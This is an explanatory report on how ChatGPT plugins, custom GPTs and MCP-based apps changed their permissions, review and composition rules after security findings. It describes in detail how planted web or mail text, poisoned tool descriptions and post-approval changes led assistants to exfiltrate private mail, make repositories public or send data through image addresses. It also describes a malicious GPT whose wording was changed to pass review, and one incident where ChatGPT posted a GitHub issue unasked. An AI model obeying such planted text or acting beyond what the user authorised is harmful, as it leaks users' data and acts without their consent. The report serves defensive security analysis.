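# How AI tool marketplaces have changed their designs in response to security findings

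## How AI tool marketplaces work and how one tool can attack through another

An AI tool marketplace is where users of AI assistants find tools written by third parties. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, which by itself can only produce text. A tool is a function outside the model that the assistant can call, for example to read a web page, search a mailbox or send a message. Some marketplaces are directories, whose operators review tools before listing them. Others are registries, which mainly record who published what. Since 2023, security researchers have shown that text from one tool can make an assistant misuse another. Operators have changed what tools may do, how they vet tools and which tools may work together. Whether those changes stop the attacks depends on how an assistant and its tools exchange text.

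Vendors have reused several names, so the terms need defining. The host is the application that runs the model and calls tools for the user; ChatGPT, Claude and coding agents such as Cursor are all hosts. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's first third-party tools, the 2023 plugins, in March of that year and closed them in spring 2024. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT set up for one purpose, with their own instructions and sometimes their own outside connections, called actions or apps. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). MCP is an open standard, and a program that offers tools through it is an MCP server. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. OpenAI has since revived the word plugin for packages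 that work in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. These 2026 plugins can hold skills, a connection to an MCP server, or both, according to OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*.

### The loop between model, host and tool

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request to use a tool. Other software carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model's context is everything available to it when it writes its next words, including standing instructions, the user's messages and earlier tool results.

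Tools enter that context before the model has called any of them. For each tool, the host supplies a name, an input format and a tool description, in which the developer explains what the tool does and when to use it. Anthropic's programming interface builds these definitions into the system prompt, the block of instructions at the start of the context, and Anthropic's *Define tools* calls a detailed description "by far the most important factor in tool performance". Developers therefore have reason to write long descriptions, and models have been trained to rely on them. The model sees the description and whatever the tool returns, but not the tool's code. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2024), a study of the 2023 plugins, pointed to two weaknesses in this arrangement: arbitrary third parties develop the tools, so a platform cannot implicitly trust them, and natural language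 can be interpreted in more than one way.

When the model generates a tool call, the host runs it with the user's authority. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* says that even after a company's administrator has added a custom MCP tool, each user must link an account before using it. Where applicable, this is done through OAuth, a standard for granting a program access without giving it a password. From then on, the mail service receives requests that carry the user's permission, but it has no way to detect what led the model to make them.

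In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host opens a separate client, or connection, for each server, and servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" one another. But the same document makes the host responsible for gathering context across all those clients. The model therefore reads text from both the mail server and the web server in one sequence, and chooses the next call based on all of it.

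### A web page that sends mail

Suppose a user has connected a web reader and a mail tool that can search and send email, both from reputable publishers. The user wants a summary of a hotel's web page. Someone has planted text on that page addressed to any assistant that reads it, perhaps in a colour that people cannot see against the background.

1. The host places the descriptions of both tools in the model's context.
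2. The user asks for the summary.
3. The model requests the page through the web reader, and the host fetches it.
4. The page's text returns to the context, planted text included.
5. The model treats the planted text as part of its task and requests a search of the mailbox.
6. The host runs the search with the user's authority, and private messages enter the context.
7. The model requests a new message to an outside address, with the contents of those messages in it.
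8. The host has the mail tool send it, and the model then writes a perfectly good summary of the hotel page.

Both tools worked correctly. The web reader returned the page as it was, and the mail tool sent what an authorised program asked it to send. The fault arose at step 5 through prompt injection, in which the model obeys text from an outside source as if it were an instruction from the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form, the attacker never talks to the assistant and only leaves text where the assistant will probably retrieve it. They argued that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions, and they foresaw attacks on personal assistants that read and send mail and hold personal data. That same year, a researcher demonstrated a web-to-mail chain against ChatGPT's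 plugins.

The host in this example is a confused deputy, a program that one party tricks into using authority granted by another. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) draws on Hardy's 1988 description of a privileged program that "serves two masters" and cannot keep their authority separate. A modern agent's two masters are the person who installed it and whichever remote document or tool description it last retrieved. Hardy's remedy was to make each request carry its own permission, so that one party's request could not use the other's rights. A host lacks this separation if it holds a standing permission to send mail that any request from the model can use.

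In a cross-tool attack, content or a description from one tool causes the host to misuse a different tool. Data can leak this way even when no tool appears to be sending it. In its guide to connecting models to MCP servers, OpenAI describes a web page that tells the model to look up a customer in a company's sales database and put the customer's email address into a URL. Fetching that URL discloses the email address even though the database tool can only read, so labeling a tool read-only doesn't guarantee that its data stays private.

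Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog adopts the term. A mail tool that can both read and send has all three by itself, since anyone can put text in an inbox. The web reader in the example only gives the attacker a second way to deliver untrusted content.

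Such attacks often fail. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refuses in most of the cases the company knows of because of its safety training. It also describes a 2025 attack, hidden in an email, that worked 50% of the time with one particular user request. OpenAI has written that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025). If so, a defence has to make step 5 rarer and also limit what happens after it.

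### Where the hostile text comes from

In the hotel example, the text arrived in content that a non-malicious tool fetched. Attackers can use almost any channel that outsiders can write to. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* mentions a calendar invitation that led to the disclosure of emails through ordinary calendar and mail connections. Such text can also trigger an agent by accident. The security blog Embrace The Red, in *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, describes how an old test text, left in a work ticket for a different agent, caused ChatGPT to look for a Slack tool to post a message.

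An attack can also come from a tool's description, without any web page. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) reported an experiment in which the security company connected Cursor to a trusted server with a mail tool and to a malicious server whose only tool claimed to add numbers. The adding tool's description contained false guidance about the mail tool, and Cursor then sent all mail to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The model didn't have to call the adding tool for the attack to work, because the tool's description was already in the context. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explained that a poisoned description takes effect at step 1, before there is any call for the user to approve, and that the model carries the attack across to servers that MCP had isolated from each other.

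The third source is a post-approval change, in which a tool's behaviour, text or linked content changes after the tool passes review. Invariant Labs called the Model Context Protocol (MCP) version a "rug pull", in which a server shows a clean description when the user approves it and a poisoned one later. The protocol has to allow some changes because developers improve their tools, and under the current specification a server's set of tools may change over time. Many MCP servers run on the publisher's own machines, so the publisher can replace the code without changing the description, and neither the user nor the marketplace receives a new version to inspect.

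Some of these attacks take much more effort than others. Planting content requires only a page or an email that some assistant will read, whereas a poisoned description has to get into a marketplace and onto a user's host. Changing a tool after approval requires the attacker to run an acceptable tool for a while or take over someone else's.

### Permissions, review and limits on combination

A permission model is the set of rules on what a tool may do and when the user or an administrator must agree. Some of these rules apply when the user links the mailbox, before the example begins. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* guidance for plugin developers calls for least privilege, meaning that a tool should request only the access it needs. If the mail tool had no permission to send, the chain would stop at step 7. The other rules apply just before the host runs a call, at steps 6 and 8. The MCP specification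 recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that the host show the call's inputs before running it. OpenAI's interface for developers requests approval for each call by default, but developers can turn these requests off for servers they trust.

At step 8, an attentive user would see an unfamiliar address and refuse, but only if the screen shows the address. In another of Invariant Labs' experiments, Cursor asked for confirmation but hid the full input, including a secret key that was being sent out. Trail of Bits doubted that people check carefully even when they can, and wrote of the "human-as-the-rubber-stamp". To reduce the number of confirmation requests, some hosts rely on annotations, which are labels that a developer puts on a tool to declare, for example, that it only reads data or that it can destroy data. The host may then skip confirmation for a read-only tool.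 In the hotel example, that would let the mailbox search at step 6 run without confirmation. A dishonest developer can also mislabel a tool, which is why the MCP specification tells hosts to distrust annotations from servers they do not already trust. Some permission decisions are left to users, with a warning. OpenAI, for example, puts *Elevated Risk labels* on features whose risks the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address, and lets users decide whether to turn them on.

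A review process checks a tool and its publisher before and after listing. It acts before step 1 and can catch problems such as a poisoned description. It can do very little against the hotel page, since both tools should pass review. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point with two ordinary developer tools, one that inspects configuration files and one that sends messages to a web address. Scanners and model-based reviewers certify each as harmless, yet the two tools can leak credentials when used in sequence. Changes after approval require repeated review or pinning, which Invariant Labs recommended. With pinning, the host stores a fingerprint of the description the user approved and checks it before running the tool. Pinning a description does not detect a change in a remote server's behaviour if the description stays the same.

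A composition limit is a rule on which tools, or which kinds of access, may be active together in one session. It can apply at step 1, by preventing the web reader and the mail tool from loading together, or after step 4, by disabling the mail tool once outside text has come in. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a simple version by Tim Kellogg, which marks a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action, and has the agent avoid mixing the two. OpenAI's guide suggests that a developer who wants to compare a public announcement with private customer records gather the public facts in a request that has only web search, then pass them to a second request that has only the internal database. Even if planted text survives among the facts, the second request has no web tool through which to send records out. More formal limits track where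 data came from and where it may go.

Keeping tools apart in this way makes an assistant less useful. A host that never allows web content and mail in the same session cannot read a page and email a summary to a colleague, and tasks like this are much of what people want an assistant for.

It also matters who can apply each defence. A marketplace can review tools one by one, but according to the MCP blog post, whether a mail search is safe depends on what else is in the session, and only the host knows that. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts MCP attacks by the earliest of six layers, from the model's maker to the registry, where someone could enforce a defence. It maps existing academic and industry defences onto those layers and finds that they concentrate on individual tools, with persistent gaps in the host's coordination of tools, the transport of messages and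 the supply chain. OpenAI runs both a marketplace and a host, so it could close some of these gaps itself, but the operator of an open registry cannot control what other people's hosts load alongside a listed tool.

### What the evidence can show

Vendors' documents are the best record of what changed, but they seldom include the reasons, and vendors may replace a help page without leaving any record of the old one. Case reports such as the Cursor experiments show that an attack is possible on a particular host at a particular time, but not how often it happens. Counts of whole marketplaces can show how common a risky feature is, but a suspicious tool description doesn't show that anyone has been harmed.

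Controlled experiments measure how well a defence works under set conditions. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026), for example, tested skills that leave poisoned files for later sessions. A defence that restored the record of each file's origin and advised the agent before it acted cut the attacks' success rate from 69.5% to 10.9% across three agent set-ups. This large effect was measured on a fixed benchmark and may not carry over to a live marketplace, where attackers choose their own text. AI marketplaces are too young to show how rules hold up over many years, but browser extension, phone app and voice assistant stores have that record. Programs in those stores mostly did not follow instructions in the content they read, so the comparison is closer for permissions and review than for prompt injection.

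Below, "in response to" a finding means that the vendor said the finding prompted the change. Where a change merely came after a finding, the text gives only the order of events. Annotations, for example, shipped in the MCP revision of 26 March 2025, before Invariant Labs' warning about poisoned descriptions appeared on 1 April, even though they look like a reply to it. For a later proposal to label trust and sensitivity, the maintainers do give a reason. They say that GitHub and OpenAI wrote it together because of gaps they had met while running MCP in production.

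OpenAI presents Safe Url, which checks whether ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, as its answer to attacks that get past the model's training. In the same post, OpenAI describes the 2025 email attack but does not say that the report of it prompted the safeguard. Embrace The Red noted that OpenAI required custom connections for its research agent to follow a search-and-fetch pattern, which excluded tools that change or delete data, and inferred that the company "seems to have considered" the threat. This inference is plausible but does not establish OpenAI's reasons, which the company did not state there.

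## ChatGPT's first plugins and custom GPTs, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI had evidence of prompt injection through plugins before it let the public install any. Its launch post, *ChatGPT plugins* (23 March 2023), describes red-teaming exercises, in which staff and outside testers attack a product to find its weaknesses. The testers found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out "sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent email, get around safety restrictions and misuse information that ChatGPT sent them. OpenAI wrote that it was using these findings to restrict risky plugin behaviour, show users more clearly what plugins were doing, and open access gradually. A few weeks after the launch post, Dan Hendrycks, one of the testers, told the Financial Times (2023) that plugins risked a world in which humans were "out of the loop".

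The most specific safeguards in the launch post covered the two plugins that OpenAI ran itself. The web browser could make only GET requests, which fetch pages, so it could not submit forms. The code interpreter ran programs in a sealed environment with no internet access. Developers at other companies supplied a specification listing their plugin's operations and a manifest, a short file that included a description written for the model. Users chose their plugins when they started a conversation, so a web reader and a mail plugin chosen together shared one context from the first message.

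Users could have at most three plugins active, according to guides from MIT Sloan and the training company Pluralsight, and could switch them on or off only at the start of a conversation, according to O'Reilly's *ChatGPT, Now with Plugins*. This was in effect a composition limit, but it is unclear whether OpenAI meant it as one. The launch post does not mention a maximum, and Pluralsight guessed that OpenAI doubted the plugins would work well together or feared that too many would degrade ChatGPT. Either way, it was a weak security measure, because it restricted the number of plugins but not what each could reach, and the best-known attack of 2023 needed only two.

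### Reading mail through Zapier

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind Embrace The Red, first noticed the problem when he had ChatGPT open a web page and text on the page caused it to start a harmless flight search in Expedia's plugin without further input from him. He then looked for a plugin with broader permissions and found one from Zapier, an automation service connecting other companies' applications. After a user signed in through OAuth and granted access, ChatGPT could use Zapier to read mail, files and Slack messages.

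Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on Embrace The Red, demonstrates an attack that begins when the victim asks ChatGPT to open a page through WebPilot, a third-party browsing plugin. The page contains planted instructions to find the latest email, summarise it in 20 words and append the summary to a web address on the attacker's server. ChatGPT gets the email through Zapier, then has WebPilot load the address, which sends the summary to the attacker. Willison (2023) linked to the demonstration on 19 May and described it as the first working proof of concept he had seen of prompt injection taking private data through ChatGPT plugins.

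Rehberger's planted text also stated that ChatGPT did not have to ask for permission. He included this line because the model sometimes did ask. An attacker who can influence the model can also influence its decision about whether to ask the user, so a dependable confirmation has to come from software outside the model.

He called the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, a long-known attack on web browsers. In that attack, a hostile page makes the visitor's browser send a command to another site where the visitor is logged in, and the second site accepts the command because it comes from the visitor's browser. Here, ChatGPT was the confused deputy between WebPilot and Zapier, as the browser is between the two sites.

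Zapier then added a confirmation step that required the user to be logged in. Rehberger stressed the login because an attacker could otherwise have told ChatGPT to open the confirmation link itself. He attributes the change to his finding in a post that thanks the company for acting promptly. Zapier's *Use AI actions within an AI app*, a help page for the product that followed the plugin, describes such a step, in which the user opens a preview, checks each field and edits it if necessary, and presses a button to run the action. The AI application cannot use the results until the user confirms, so this check covers reading, such as a mailbox search, as well as sending.

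In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer named Saif asked how to protect users of Email by Nylas, another plugin with access to mail. Saif thought Zapier's approach of sending users to its site to approve every request made the product worse, and wanted a middle ground. One reply pointed to OpenAI's careers page, and another said that any known, easy solutions would already be in use.

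Rehberger wanted OpenAI to fix the problem in ChatGPT rather than leave it to each developer. He proposed that plugins should not be able to invoke one another by default, especially for high-stakes operations, and that users should see which plugin ChatGPT was about to call and what data it would send. He also wanted ChatGPT and its plugins to treat each other's messages as untrusted.

### The rule that plugins must ask first

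OpenAI instead made developers responsible for safeguards. In the forum thread *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases*, Dariel asked why OpenAI had rejected a video plugin, and another member replied with what appear to be lines from the company's review criteria. These required plugins to enforce user confirmation before taking an action, "see Zapier for an example of this", and to use OAuth if they acted in the world. The reference to Zapier is the best evidence that Rehberger's work influenced the confirmation rule, because Zapier had added that step after his demonstration. Rehberger felt "slightly responsible" for the rule. The criteria do not name his finding, so the connection is a strong inference but not confirmed.

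He soon had evidence that OpenAI was not enforcing the rule, because its store listed plugins that broke it. For Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he downloaded the details of every plugin in the store and counted 445 approved plugins. Of these, 51 (about 11%) used OAuth, and he took this as a sign that a plugin could act as the user or see personal data. He tried a few of the 51 and found more that were open to cross-plugin request forgery, which could, among other things, expose personal data and run code on remote machines. He didn't report how many he tried, so the store's failure rate can't be calculated from his results.

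One of them was Chat with Code, which let ChatGPT work with a user's account on GitHub, the code-hosting service. In Rehberger's demonstration, a web page opened through WebPilot caused ChatGPT to make all of the user's private repositories public. An attacker could steal private code the same way. Rehberger wrote that he had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times over several months, with little or no response. He had also written to plugin developers, but some never answered and some of their listed addresses no longer worked.

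OpenAI removed Chat with Code after an accident became public. A Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had posted an issue to GitHub without being asked, in a conversation with both Chat with Code and a link-reading plugin enabled. The story reached the front page of the technology forum Hacker News, and a few hours later OpenAI took the plugin down for failing to require confirmation, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*. The timing suggests that the public complaint prompted the removal. Rehberger's demonstration, published earlier, had not led OpenAI to remove the plugin, and other vulnerable plugins stayed in the store.

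Developers' complaints suggest that reviewers were checking plugins, but often for things other than security. In *What to do if your plugin is rejected, find help*, a developer says a plugin was rejected because a description contained the word "plugin". In *OpenAI Rejecting Code Execution Plugins for no reason*, Haseeb reported that OpenAI had refused to relist an approved plugin that ran code, although only its web address had changed. OpenAI reversed the decision after Haseeb messaged an employee. These are individual complaints from developers with an interest in the outcome, but they are consistent with Rehberger's account of uneven review.

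Developers could also get a plugin approved with a modest set of operations and add others later without another review. OpenAI's documentation, as a developer quotes it in the first of those forum threads, required developers to go back through the plugin store to update a manifest. But ChatGPT fetched the newest specification at each request, so changes to the specification reached users immediately.

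Even if perfectly enforced, the rule would have left a gap, because it covered "taking an action", which a developer could easily interpret as sending, deleting or changing something. Embrace The Red pointed out that plugin forgery also works on operations that only read data. In the browser version of the attack, the hostile page can usually trigger a request but cannot read the response, so attackers target requests that change something. ChatGPT does receive the response, and planted text can direct it to pass that response on. In the Zapier demonstration, the step that sent the data out also looked like a read, so a rule requiring users to confirm only writes would have allowed both steps without confirmation.

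### Sign-in flaws and the end of the plugin store

Salt Labs, the research arm of the company Salt Security, found a different kind of weakness in the summer of 2023. It lay in how users connected plugins to their accounts and did not depend on the model obeying anything. SecurityWeek describes three flaws:

- In ChatGPT itself, an attacker could send a link that installed a malicious plugin on the victim's account without asking for confirmation. What the victim typed could then go to the attacker.
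- In AskTheCode, a GitHub plugin built by PluginLab.AI, an attacker could take over a victim's GitHub account without the victim clicking anything.
- In several plugins, including Charts by Kesem AI, an attacker could take over the account associated with the plugin if the victim clicked a crafted link.

The first flaw came from a missing safeguard in ChatGPT's use of OAuth. An application normally attaches a random value to each sign-in to check that the same person starts and finishes it. TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins* reports that ChatGPT used a value an attacker could guess. An analyst quoted in the article called OAuth redirect manipulation "a well-trod problem" that tends to recur in new technologies.

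According to SC Media, Salt Labs reported the flaws to OpenAI in July 2023 and to the plugin developers in September, and saw no sign that anyone had exploited them. Salt Security (2024) announced on 13 March 2024 that all three companies had fixed them. The fixes followed private reports of specific bugs, so their cause is clearer than that of most changes in this period. They did not address cross-tool attacks, which do not require a flaw in the sign-in process.

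Six days after that announcement, on 19 March, OpenAI stopped users from installing plugins or starting conversations with them. Existing conversations could continue until 9 April, according to the forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. The reasons OpenAI gave concerned features and demand rather than security. Its help article cited the adoption of custom GPTs by users and builders, with hundreds of thousands of GPTs already in the GPT Store, compared with a little over 1,000 plugins in the plugin store. In a later version quoted in Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI said that GPTs contained many improvements plugin users had asked for and had "full feature parity" with plugins. Demand had already been in doubt in June 2023, when Willison noted a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a blog post since withdrawn, that plugins had not yet shown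 product-market fit.

### What custom GPTs changed

OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023 and is now retiring them. The builder of a custom GPT chose its tools, whereas users of the 2023 plugins had picked their own. The builder set up the GPT's files, built-in capabilities such as web search, and connections to outside services.

Those connections came in two forms, actions and apps. For an action, the builder describes an outside programming interface, gives its server address and chooses how to sign in. An app connects to a service that the user links. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, a GPT can use actions or apps, but not both at once. This restriction may improve security by keeping a server chosen by the builder out of the same GPT as, say, the user's mailbox app, though OpenAI does not give that as its purpose. The rule still allows many dangerous combinations. Zapier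 told GPT builders that they could use more than 30,000 of its actions together with OpenAI's web browsing. A builder could therefore combine an untrusted page and a private mailbox, the two halves of Rehberger's attack, in a single GPT without breaking the rule.

Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*, mapped how data enters and leaves a custom GPT through conversation, files, the network, program execution and signed-in services. They identified 26 ways to attack through these routes and confirmed 19 of them at least partly in real settings. In one test, a GPT's action pointed to an attacker's page on GitHub, but ChatGPT showed the user only "Talking to github.com", so the user could approve the site without knowing which page the GPT would visit. The study concentrates on malicious builders and users, so it is less informative about an honest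 GPT that reads a poisoned page for an honest user.

ChatGPT now asked users for some of the confirmations that OpenAI had previously left plugin developers to request. A builder can mark each operation in an action as consequential or not, and OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* gives the example of booking and paying for a hotel room as consequential. This setting determines whether the user sees an "always allow" button, which stops further requests for that operation.

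| Builder's setting | GET requests | All other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential | Confirm every time | Confirm every time |
| Not consequential | "Always allow" offered | "Always allow" offered |
| No setting | "Always allow" offered | Confirm every time |

This is close to what Rehberger had asked for, because the host enforces the confirmation and planted text cannot make the model skip it. It came after his request, but OpenAI's documentation explains it only as giving builders and users more control over actions. The defaults kept the weakness he had described. GET requests normally retrieve data, so if a builder does not set the flag, users can approve a mailbox search once and never be asked again. The type of request is also a poor guide to the risk, since a page request had carried the stolen summary to Rehberger's server. The flag, like an annotation, also depends on the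 reliability of the person who sets it.

Microsoft adopted the same flag and defaults for plugins in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its confirmation prompt also shows the user the data Copilot is about to send. At first, when a developer marked an operation as inconsequential, this only gave the user an "always allow" option. According to a later version of the documentation, that setting can turn off confirmation after the first time, so the developer now decides whether to skip later confirmations, which used to be the user's choice.

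Zapier relaxed its own check inside GPTs. According to Zapier's *Create AI actions within an AI app*, its actions show a preview by default in other AI applications, but inside GPTs the user has to turn the preview on. Zapier gives no reason, though ChatGPT's own confirmation may have made a second one seem unnecessary. In October 2025, Wojciech complained in *Zapier AI Actions in ChatGPT* about having to approve every action in ChatGPT even with Zapier's preview switched off. Wojciech wanted an assistant that would work in the car, where pressing buttons isn't practical.

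Workplace administrators can restrict GPT actions to approved web domains or block them entirely, according to OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs*. The plugin store's limit of three plugins had not given them this control. Restricting domains limits where a GPT's actions can send data, whatever the model has read. Public GPTs with actions must also link to a privacy policy, but OpenAI does not audit how the outside services use the data they receive.

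### Publishing a malicious GPT

OpenAI's check on new GPTs was easy to pass. In November 2023 Rehberger built one that offered to play tic-tac-toe, asked for the user's email address and password, and secretly sent them to his server. As he recounts in Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*, OpenAI's system refused to publish the first version, whose instructions contained words such as "steal" and "malicious", but accepted it after small changes to the wording. He reported the GPT on 13 November, and two days later OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable".

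This GPT sent the data out without using an action. It had ChatGPT display an invisible image from Rehberger's server, with the stolen text in the image's address, and ChatGPT's interface sent the text when it fetched the image. Rehberger had first reported this technique in April 2023. It made the limits on tools less useful, because any conversation that could show an image could already send data out.

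OpenAI began to restrict such images in December, after Rehberger published his account on the 12th. The interface now checked whether an image was safe before loading it. Willison (2023) called this "half-baked" because OpenAI had not blocked all images from outside domains, and he expected attackers to find ways to hide data from the check. SecurityWeek reported that the attack still worked in the mobile apps, although Rehberger considered the change a step in the right direction.

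### Bringing a second GPT into a conversation

Custom GPTs do not use saved memories or earlier conversations, so a page that one GPT reads should not affect a different GPT in a later conversation. The separation is much weaker within a single conversation. On ChatGPT's website, a user can type @ and the name of another GPT to send it the next message, and OpenAI states that the conversation "keeps its current context".

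A user can combine browsing and mail across two GPTs even if neither GPT has both. Suppose someone asks a travel GPT with web browsing to summarise the hotel page with the planted text, then types @ to bring in a GPT that can read and send mail. The mail GPT's starting context includes the travel GPT's work. If the page's text is still there, the model can follow it using the mail GPT's tools. If only the summary remains, the planted text may already have shaped it.

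This path is inferred from OpenAI's description of the feature, not taken from a reported attack. It is harder to exploit than the 2023 plugins because the user has to bring in the second GPT, whereas the model could move from WebPilot to Zapier on its own. An attacker would have to wait for the user to do that or plant text that persuades them to. ChatGPT's confirmation might still stop a message from being sent, but if the user had already chosen "always allow" for the mailbox search, the model could read private mail without another confirmation.

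## ChatGPT apps and the return of plugins, 2025 to 2026

While custom GPTs were still in use, OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to outside services through MCP, at first calling these connections "connectors". OpenAI no longer requires custom connections to support search and fetch, according to its *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, but deep research, ChatGPT's research agent, can still only read from custom apps.

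OpenAI introduced apps next, on 6 October 2025. An app is an MCP server with an optional interface that appears inside the conversation. *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) named seven partners whose apps were ready that day, including Spotify, Expedia and Zillow. Other developers could build and test apps but not yet publish them, and OpenAI released draft guidelines on what a listing would require. It opened submissions and an app directory on 17 December, when it published *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025).

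In July 2026 OpenAI merged the app directory with the plugins it had been building for Codex since March. Alpic, a company that hosts MCP servers, cites OpenAI's changelog of 9 July in its post *In ChatGPT/Codex merge, OpenAI combines Apps and plugins, all based on MCP*. Developers did not have to resubmit existing apps.

ChatGPT also began choosing tools with less direction from users. When the directory opened, users ran a connected app by typing @ and its name or picking it from a menu, and OpenAI was still experimenting with suggestions. ChatGPT now uses installed plugins automatically when they are relevant, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*. Some plugins also let it respond to events, such as someone replying in a thread. An outsider's reply could therefore expose the model to planted text when no user is present.

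OpenAI encourages people to combine tools. In its example, a single prompt uses one app to retrieve internal data and another to create a ticket from it. OpenAI explains that selecting an app applies to only one message, but the results remain in the conversation. Text from a web page can therefore influence the model when the user picks a mail app several messages later.

### Review before listing

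To list a plugin in the public directory, a developer must first verify a personal or business identity. The developer then uploads the plugin as a package and, if it has an MCP server, proves control of the server's domain. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the developer does this by publishing a token from the submission portal at a fixed address on the server's hostname or an eligible parent domain.

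These two checks make it harder for a developer to list someone else's server as their own, and they give OpenAI someone to contact. Neither check shows what a tool does, and a verified company can still publish a carelessly built one.

The portal then runs automated scans. It connects to the server and reads each tool's name, description, input format and annotations, along with any general instructions the server gives the model. It also checks the listing's text and scans any skills in the package. Developers must fix certain errors before they can submit, but they can send other findings to the review team.

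For a plugin with an MCP server, the developer also supplies a video, eight test cases and a test account filled with sample data. Each of the five positive cases gives a prompt, the tools that should run and the expected result. The three negative cases describe requests the plugin should not carry out. In OpenAI's sample package for a notes plugin, the negative cases are requests to transfer $100, delete all the user's notes and show notes from a workspace the user cannot access.

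All three of those requests come from the user, and none hides a hostile instruction inside a note, which is how many cross-tool attacks would start. Reviewers may try hidden instructions themselves, but a developer can meet the requirement without testing for prompt injection. Plugins that contain only skills do not need test cases.

It is unclear how much of the review a person carries out. OpenAI refers to a review team that tests the integration and emails its feedback, but *Remote MCP server review requirements* says only that the company "may perform automated scans or manual reviews". The common reasons OpenAI lists for rejection are failed logins, wrong test results, personal data missing from the privacy policy, and annotations that do not match what a tool does. A developer can appeal by replying to the rejection email.

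In April 2026, OpenAI's *Apps SDK* documentation required developers to justify each annotation in detail when they submitted an app. *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a post on OpenAI's forum, presented these explanations as a way to prevent avoidable rejections. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* no longer require them. Automated review now flags annotations that look wrong, and developers can appeal.

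The current definitions do cover one weakness of the 2023 rules by requiring an "open world" label on any tool that searches the public web, even if it only reads. WebPilot, which sent out Rehberger's stolen summary by loading a page, would need that label today. OpenAI says annotations inform the host's safeguards but do not grant permission or replace human confirmation.

Passing review also doesn't mean that OpenAI vouches for a plugin's security. OpenAI gives some listings an "OpenAI Verified" badge for quality, reliability and usefulness, through a programme with selected developers. However, OpenAI tells organisations that the badge does not replace their own security review. Developers can submit plugins written for Claude, but OpenAI does not accept an approval from a Claude marketplace.

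Codex plugins can include hooks, scripts that run automatically at set moments, such as before or after a tool call. OpenAI currently requires developers to remove hooks before submitting a plugin to the public directory, but gives no reason. Users can still manually install plugins with hooks in the Codex desktop application, so the restriction protects only people who install plugins only from the directory.

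### What happens when a tool changes

Under the first Apps SDK rule, tool names, signatures and descriptions were "locked for safety" once an app was published. Developers had to resubmit the app to change any of them. The rule survives as a quotation in *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, an OpenAI forum thread where developers complained about it. One thought they would have to run the approved version of their server alongside the version awaiting approval. Another republished an app and found it broken while the new version awaited approval.

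The present system replaces that lock with a daily scan. OpenAI fetches the server's list of tools and compares it with the published definitions:

- If the developer has deleted a tool, OpenAI removes it from the published list as soon as a scan detects the deletion.
- A new tool becomes available after it passes automated checks.
- If a definition has changed, the old one stays in use until the new one passes.

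OpenAI judges each tool separately. In OpenAI's example, the developer of a notes plugin adds a tool for creating notes, changes the search tool and deletes the archive tool. If the scan holds back only the search change, users get the new tool, lose the archive tool and keep the old search description. If a check does not finish, OpenAI approves nothing from it. The developer can correct a held change and request another scan, or appeal to the review team, in which case automatic updates from that server pause. Changes to skills or to the listing still require a new package and a new review.

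Under both the old and the current system, a publisher cannot swap in a poisoned description that takes effect immediately. Every edit used to go back through the submission process. Now an edit that passes the automated checks can go live without anyone at OpenAI reading it, so an attacker has much to gain from writing a description that gets past the scanner. Developers had complained before OpenAI relaxed the rule, but OpenAI does not cite their complaints as the reason in its documentation.

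Developers also have ordinary commercial reasons to keep rewriting descriptions. In another forum thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a developer with a published app wanted to change only the descriptions, to "improve the hook" and help ChatGPT recognise the tools. A scanner has to distinguish such edits from attempts to manipulate the model.

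OpenAI kept a stricter rule for custom MCP servers in company workspaces. After an administrator approves a server, ChatGPT uses what OpenAI calls a "frozen" snapshot of its tools. Later changes take effect only after an administrator reviews and publishes them, and Enterprise and Edu administrators can compare the old and new versions of existing actions. This restores human review of each change, but the reviewer works for the customer. OpenAI does not vet these servers or notify administrators when one needs another review.

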